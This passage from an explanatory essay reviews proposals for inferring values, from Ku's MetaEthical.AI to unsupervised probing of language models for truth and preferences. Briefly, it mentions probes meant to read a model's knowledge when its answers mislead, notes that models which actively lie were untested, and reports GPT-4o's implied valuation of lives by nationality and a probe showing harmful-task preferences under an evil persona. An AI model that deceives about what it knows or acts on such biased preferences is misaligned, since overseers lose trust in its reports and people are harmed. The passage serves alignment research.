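The third approach, ambitious value learning, tries to infer people's values from their behavior, accurately enough that a very capable AI could safely pursue them. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain a person's behavior if they chose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to infer their values and their failings together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an AI can't separate the two from behavior alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

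They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias, and it turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The AI already has the complete policy, so further observation would add no information. It has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. Any reward function can satisfy this equation if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

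As an invented example, Ana likes to win at chess and plays well, with occasional blunders. Here are four of the pairs that fit her policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward well, with some blunders | Winning is good | She wants to win and is fairly good at it |
| Pursues the opposite of the reward, with the same blunders | Losing is good | She wants to lose and is bad at getting what she wants |
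| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly these moves, blunders included |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

All four predict the same moves, and the sensible interpretation isn't the simplest. The first and second rows differ only by two minus signs, so they are about equally complex. Any pair that fits Ana is enough to compute her policy, and a short program can turn that policy into the third or fourth row. So neither of those rows can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

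The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly how Ana's play falls short of her aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part and support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a buyer has to include the size of each such effect.

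Their remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how rational they are. These can't be learned from observation alone, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

The paper appeared two years before Ku's code and doesn't discuss it, but we can use the Ana example to apply its result to Ku's proposal. Ku's AI knows how Ana's brain works as well as what she does. *Learning human preferences*, a later post by Armstrong, calls this "white-box" knowledge, as opposed to "black-box" knowledge of only an agent's inputs and outputs. The extra information helps rule out the last two rows. Neither explains why Ana's brain looks several moves ahead and compares positions, so Ku's ambition criterion, which favors explaining as much of the brain as possible, should count heavily against both. Charity alone wouldn't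 rule out the third row, because the Ana it describes always gets exactly what she wants, like Dennett's lectern.

In the second row, by contrast, looking inside the brain doesn't help. The reversed Ana is like the umbrella creature that supposedly wants to be soaked. She fits the brain's workings as well as the ordinary Ana does, and only charity excludes her. But charity is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. Their result still holds, because Ku's method avoids the problem they identify by adding such an assumption.

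These criteria seem enough to reject the absurd interpretations, but they may still get ordinary biases wrong. If someone offers more for chocolate after seeing a high number, the most charitable interpretation is that they want chocolate more at that moment, which would treat a bias as a preference. Ku has to rely on the other criteria to prevent this, and it isn't clear that they would.

Armstrong's later research agenda is closer to Ku's approach. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the AI as starting from a person's simple preferences for one thing over another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI sorts these preferences by how high-level they are and combines them from the top down into a utility function.

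### What if the metaethics is wrong?

Ku accepted that an AI with a built-in metaethical theory might be brittle, and proposed some checks. We could use the theory of meaning to test whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory we programmed. Ideally, the AI's theory would also be self-correcting, so that an adequate starting point would eventually lead to the right theory. Ku also said that the AI should show its reasoning, and that we should judge this reasoning together with the AI's solutions to unrelated philosophical problems.

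The first check is only as reliable as Ku's theory of meaning, so it uses one half of Ku's philosophy to test the other. Testing the AI on other problems is more independent, but philosophers agree on few solutions to check its answers against.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, gives a general reason for caution in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), which doesn't discuss Ku. As an intern with no experience in the area, Wei Dai quickly broke a random number generator that someone at the company had invented and was determined to use. Such episodes teach cryptographers how easily they can be overconfident. Philosophers rarely get the same lesson, because it is hard to prove an idea broken to someone who is willing to accept its strange implications. Wei Dai objects only to building highly consequential systems that depend on new metaethical ideas, not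 to the ideas themselves.

Different metaethical theories call for different AIs, so building one on the wrong theory could be dangerous. Wei Dai argues that if there are objective moral truths, an AI should follow them, and aligning it with human values is pointless. If there are none, an AI designed to follow them could be disastrous. Wei Dai takes noncognitivism to mean that people can't be wrong about their values, in which case they don't need an AI's help in thinking about them. An AI built to Ku's specification could fail in the first and third cases. It would find objective moral truths only if people's own standards led to them, and if people can't be wrong about their values, it would overrule them to correct mistakes they hadn't made.

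Wei Dai would prefer designs that turn out acceptably under every plausible metaethical theory. If nobody can find one, Wei Dai thinks researchers should tell company leaders and governments so, and support a pause in AI development. One commenter objected that cryptographers can fall back on well-tested algorithms, while no metaethical theory has a comparable record. That is a fair point against the analogy with cryptography, but it is hardly a reason to trust a new theory more. Ku released a prototype for others to examine, which Wei Dai's position clearly allows.

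A LessWrong post from September 2023 argues that we may not need to solve metaethics first. It responds to Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), which asks why so few people work on making AIs good at philosophy. Suppose an AI carries out commands as its user intended, and a well-meaning user tells it to maximize ethical goodness. If asked, the user would agree that goodness might include things they hadn't thought of, but would deny that its meaning would change if power corrupted them. On this argument, the user's intention already covers these cases, so the AI won't do anything the user would consider clearly wrong. The remaining dangers are that the user is selfish, that their ethics differ from ours, or that weaker AIs have already manipulated people into wanting something terrible.

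This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would misunderstand an ordinary, decent request. But much of the philosophical difficulty lies in working out what the user "intended". If the user's answers conflict, or the user has no settled view, the AI has to decide what they really meant, which is the kind of problem Ku's higher-order standards are supposed to solve. A commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that if there is no single right way to do philosophy, people have more reason to decide which ways they endorse before they hand the work to something smarter.

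### Could anyone use it?

An early commenter on the 2019 post called Ku's approach "practically unworkable" because of its assumptions, but added that it might serve as a model of the ideal, as AIXI does. Another commenter expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute. When Ku asked for an example, the commenter quoted the code's descriptions of its two main steps, finding each brain's decision algorithm and finding its "rational self's values".

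Ku answered that the specification defines both steps by how the brain would respond to every possible input. The only uncomputable part Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, and a finite approximation could replace it. The rest should be computable, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

Nobody in the exchange met Ku's challenge by naming another step that was uncomputable in principle. But a well-defined function can still give the wrong answer. Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, and had tested them on simple cases, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Ku expected many bugs in the rest, though mostly minor ones. Tests like these can catch programming errors, but they can't show that the result for a human brain would be what that person should value.

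Ku thinks a practical AI could make its best guess about human values from ordinary data about people, as long as it has an accurate concept of what it is trying to estimate. An objection to Christiano's proposal suggests that this may not be enough. Christiano's definition recovers the person's brain from scans by brute-force search. If we replaced the scans with a cryptographic hash, a string computed from them that no realistic computer could reverse, the definition would still pick out the same goal given unlimited computation. But a real AI couldn't even learn from the definition that torturing people is probably bad.

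Ku's specification might likewise be correct and still give a limited AI no guidance. Christiano replied that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. Ku's AI could do this too, but it would then depend at first on the ordinary moral judgments that the specification is meant to improve on.

### Wider reception

One LessWrong commenter called MetaEthical.AI the most sophisticated sketch they had seen of how to make a human-friendly AI. They considered it a third milestone, after Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal and Christiano's 2016 work on capability amplification, and thought Ku's scheme could conceivably be sufficient. They were sure that a version using approximate models could be built, but didn't say how.

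In 2020 another reader, who had spent about an hour on the project and had trouble understanding it, asked whether anyone had reviewed it. They also asked whether Ku explains where the AI's models come from. Ku doesn't, because the specification assumes them. The reader also worried that whatever in the world best matches a person's concept might not be what the person wants to refer to. Someone replied that they didn't know the answers.

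MetaEthical.AI also comes first in a list of proposals for "formal alignment", which means writing down a mathematical goal that leads to good outcomes when pursued, then building an AI that pursues it. Ku's project addresses only the first step. The list describes it as "describing ethics directly, i think?", which suggests that even a sympathetic specialist hadn't studied it closely.

QACI, a related proposal by Leake and Persson, doesn't need a theory of beliefs, desires or ethics. Someone stores a question on a computer and later stores an answer. The AI has to work out what the answer would have been if the question had been different, for example if it had asked for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The AI then tries to choose an action that would score well. Most of the mathematics is about how to locate the stored question in a complete description of the universe, and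 what it means to replace that question with another. This is difficult, but a computer file is easier to specify than a desire because its content is exact. As in Christiano's design, the ethics comes from whoever writes the answer, so Ku's complaint about importing people's biases applies to QACI too.

Ku wanted more people to examine the code, and described it as a scaffold in which others could replace a component with a different philosophical theory. But there is little detailed public criticism of the code, and most of the discussion concerns Ku's assumptions and general approach. The objection about rankings and gambles is one exception.

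## Finding concepts inside AI models by the relations they satisfy

Nobody can run Ku's specification on a human brain, but researchers can record every internal state of an AI model, so they can try something like the specification's first step there. Ku and Alex Mennen collaborated on this idea with Kaarel Hänni, Georgios Kaklamanos, Kay Kozaronek and Walter Laurito, a team from the Winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training program for AI alignment researchers. Hänni wrote up the result in a post, *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, and credits Ku and Mennen with "a large fraction of the ideas" in it.

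### Ramsification

When a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple function that reads a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, from these activations. Researchers usually fit probes to labeled examples, but sometimes nobody has the labels. For example, if a model assigned utilities to outcomes, we wouldn't know those utilities in advance. Hänni proposes writing down the relations that a concept must satisfy, then searching the activations for something that satisfies them.

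This closely resembles Ramsification, which Hänni learned about from a talk by Ku. Ramsification defines a theory's terms as whatever makes the theory's statements true, or as nearly true as possible. Hänni borrows an example from Wikipedia: "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." To Ramsify this theory, we look for a kind of thing and a property that fit all three sentences, and call them "electron" and "charge". If nothing fits perfectly, we choose the pair that makes the sentences wrong in the fewest cases. Ku's talk was the only presentation Hänni knew of that allowed for error. A search inside real models must allow for it because those models are unlikely to satisfy any relation exactly.

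Strange meanings can fit too. Suppose "electron" meant thundercloud, and "charge" meant being either a thundercloud or a feather. Electrons would then have charge and cause lightning, and at least some things with charge would tickle. Hänni expects that convoluted meanings will nearly always fit a theory well, and says it isn't clear which meanings we are allowed to choose from. The proposed solution to both problems is to choose only from features that a trained AI model has learned, since training on a useful task should favor natural categories over "thundercloud or feather".

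Researchers turn each relation into an equation and define a loss, a number that measures how far the probe's outputs are from satisfying the equations. They then adjust the probe to make the loss as small as possible. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Hänni is betting that if the concept is natural enough and the loss is well designed, the direction with the lowest loss will be the one along which the model represents the concept.

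### Truth as the main example

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already done this for truth. They turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The loss for each pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

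The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second pushes the smaller probability toward zero, and the first then pushes the other toward one.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything if the loss lacked the second term, or 0 to everything if it lacked the first. The last row has the first row's answers swapped and the same loss, so the method separates the statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated it using whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy.

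A probe could also satisfy both relations just by detecting whether a statement ends in "Yes" or "No". To rule out this wrong solution, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

The probes were 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any bias toward one answer, were 67.2% accurate, and probes fitted to the correct labels reached 83.7%. So two simple relations recovered much of the available information about truth, at least on these datasets.

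Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar prompt, and not the errors in it, may have caused the drop, because the model behaved much the same when the example questions had correct answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that the probe tracked the model's knowledge rather than its output. The paper didn't test models that were actively lying.

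### Searching for beliefs and preferences

Hänni's post proposes similar searches for many other concepts, including syntax, conserved quantities in physics and a game-playing model's search over possible moves. The team had not run any of the newly proposed experiments when the post appeared, and Hänni warned that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

One proposal was to look for beliefs that obey all the rules of logic, not only the rule about negation. If a probe treats "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also treat "Q" as true. Its probabilities should be consistent too. If it gives a 50% probability to a tower being between 300 and 320 meters tall, and 30% to its being between 320 and 340, it should give 80% to its being between 300 and 340. Hänni suggests starting with carefully chosen sentences of this kind, because ordinary language blurs logical distinctions. For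 example, it is often unclear whether a sentence beginning "Suppose that..." expresses a condition, an implication or just two claims in a row.

Another proposal was to find a model's preferences using the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. These concern choices among lotteries, and there are four:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
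- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **The Archimedean property:** if B lies between A and C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.
- **Independence:** mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

An agent that satisfies these axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The search would present pairs of lotteries to a model and look for a feature that satisfies the axioms, with one loss term per axiom.

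But Hänni points out that the expectation of any random variable also satisfies them. Suppose the lotteries are over holidays, and the model has a feature that tracks expected rainfall. Ranking the holidays by expected rainfall is complete and transitive, and it satisfies the other two axioms. The search could return this feature even if rain played no part in the model's choices. The axioms guarantee that preferences have the form of an expected value, but they don't help identify which of a model's many expected values is its utility. Hänni suggests prompting or further training the model to make its preferences more prominent.

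### Finding the wrong feature

The search for truth has the same weakness. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize Burns's loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" statement and 0 for the "No" statement when the question contains the letter "k", and the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero on every question. The theorem doesn't show that a simple probe could compute this property from a model's activations, or that the search would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

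In one experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of prompts asking about the sentiment of movie reviews, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes mostly learned Alice's opinion.

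"Banana" interferes even though it appears in both statements of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this may be because the model represents combinations, such as whether a prompt has either "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". That combination flips between the two statements, as truth does.

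Laurito and Hänni were on the original team. The paper offers a partial fix. The method averages the activations of the two statements in each pair, which should cancel out the information about truth but keep the information about "Banana" or "Shed". It then groups similar averages and normalizes each group separately, which removes the differences between groups. On Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy from 53% to 77% with the random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinions. Probes fitted to the correct labels reached 94% and 85% on the same two tests.

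The fix doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. When Laurito and colleagues wrote the prompt as if a careful Professor Smith were being asked the questions, the probes were 76% accurate, compared with about 66% under a plain prompt, with or without the new normalization. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in better methods, because a simulated character's beliefs can satisfy consistency relations too. If they are right, adding more rules of logic, as Hänni proposes, would help with the "Banana" problem but not with a simulated character, such as Alice, whose beliefs are logically consistent.

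Later work also casts doubt on how much the logical relation contributes. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn on five datasets where the full method was 87% to 100% accurate. Accuracy was 60% to 70% with only the requirement that probabilities add up to one, and 81% to 100% with only the confidence term. They found that the confidence term steers the probe toward directions in which activations vary a lot, and in these datasets truth is often one of them.

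The first direction a method finds isn't always the intended concept. Schouten and Bloem replaced the search for a direction with a calculation that returns several candidates in order. On a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the first direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", it separated "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him" by mood rather than plausibility. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The relations usefully narrowed the options, but someone still had to look at the candidates and choose.

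Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including some that use labeled easy questions to help with hard ones. None was reliable when another feature was more prominent than truth. On political statements, nearly all of them tracked political leaning more closely than correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. The methods were also about as confident about normative political claims as about arithmetic, though an ideal method would be much less confident about the political claims. This is a bad sign for extending these searches to moral questions. The paper did not test richer consistency relations, so it remains unclear whether Hänni's fuller logical search would do better.

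*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization*, a related method that works on labels instead of activations. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method, without human labels, performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. So coherence can be useful in practice, but good performance where people can check the answers doesn't rule out the failures that Canavan and colleagues found.

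### Inferring preferences from choices

For preferences, the most successful work has avoided searching by axioms alone. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. To allow for inconsistent answers, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

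Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the normal bell curve. If x and y have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The larger models had consistent preferences. For the largest, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. The larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, which expected utility theory requires them to equal. Mazeika and colleagues then trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from activations, and the probes worked better in larger models.

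These probes are supervised, and their labels come from the model's own choices. This avoids Hänni's problem of having no labels. It also handles the rainfall example, because a feature that tracked rainfall would predict the choices badly unless the model had preferences about rain. But it relies on the model's answers reflecting its preferences, whereas Burns's method was appealing partly because it might work even when a model's answers were misleading.

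Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further and tested whether the direction found by such a probe affects behavior. They fitted a probe to choices among thousands of tasks, and on Gemma-3-27B its predictions for new tasks correlated at about 0.87 with the fitted utilities. Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction, up for one task and down for the other, moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

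The same probe gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones when the model acted as its usual assistant, and higher scores when a prompt told it to play an evil character. So the direction seems to reflect what the current character prefers. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. Anyone who wants to know what "the model" prefers must first decide whether that means the default assistant, some other character or something common to them all.

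### How close this is to MetaEthical.AI

In a footnote, Hänni calls the approach "very similar to the syntactic part" of MetaEthical.AI, with AI models in place of brains. In that part, Ku searches for a decision algorithm before giving any account of what its states are about. Both methods start from what beliefs or preferences must be like, allow for some error, and look for physical states that fit. Both also favor short descriptions. Hänni argues that a concept must be very natural for the model if a few relations are enough to locate it.

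However, Ku's specification requires much more than Burns's probe, which looks only for truth. The beliefs and preferences it attributes to an agent must together explain the agent's choices for every possible input, and account for as much of the brain as possible. These extra requirements would help with the failures described above. A "Banana" detector is a poor candidate for a belief if nothing the model does depends on it, and a rainfall feature is a poor candidate for a utility if the model doesn't base its choices on rainfall. Hänni mentions a version closer to Ku's, in which we would look for beliefs and goals that stand in the right relations to each other, but calls it "hyperoptimistic" and says it would require a solved decision theory. Ku can require all this because the specification assumes unlimited computation.

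A probe can also be accurate without capturing what causes a model's behavior. A model might hold the same information in several places and use only some of them, so the probe could be reading from a place that has little influence on the output. Hänni accepts this, since we might be content to interpret a model without being able to edit it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the data was poor at changing the model's behavior. It scored 0.156 on the paper's measure, while an average of several probes scored 0.530. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe passed a test of causal influence, but researchers have to run such tests separately because accuracy doesn't establish that influence.

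Working out meaning is also easier for the researchers than for Ku. They can read the sentences they give the model, so if a probe responds to "Are cats mammals? Yes", they already know which claim it is about. Ku's AI would have to work out the content of a thought from the brain's sensory inputs and the way it reasons.

The largest difference is that finding a model's preferences doesn't establish what anyone should value. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Even if a probe measured that preference perfectly, the preference would be a terrible basis for an AI's goals. The researchers responded by retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which replaces one set of preferences with another that they chose. Ku would instead ask what people's own higher-order standards would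 lead them to value, a step the concept search lacks.

Ku describes philosophy as basically either conceptual analysis, which turns an unclear question into a well-defined empirical or mathematical one, or reasoning about what we ought to do, feel or believe. Hänni's framework automates some conceptual analysis. It could help locate a model's concept of goodness, if the model has one, but whether to act on that concept is a question about what we ought to do.
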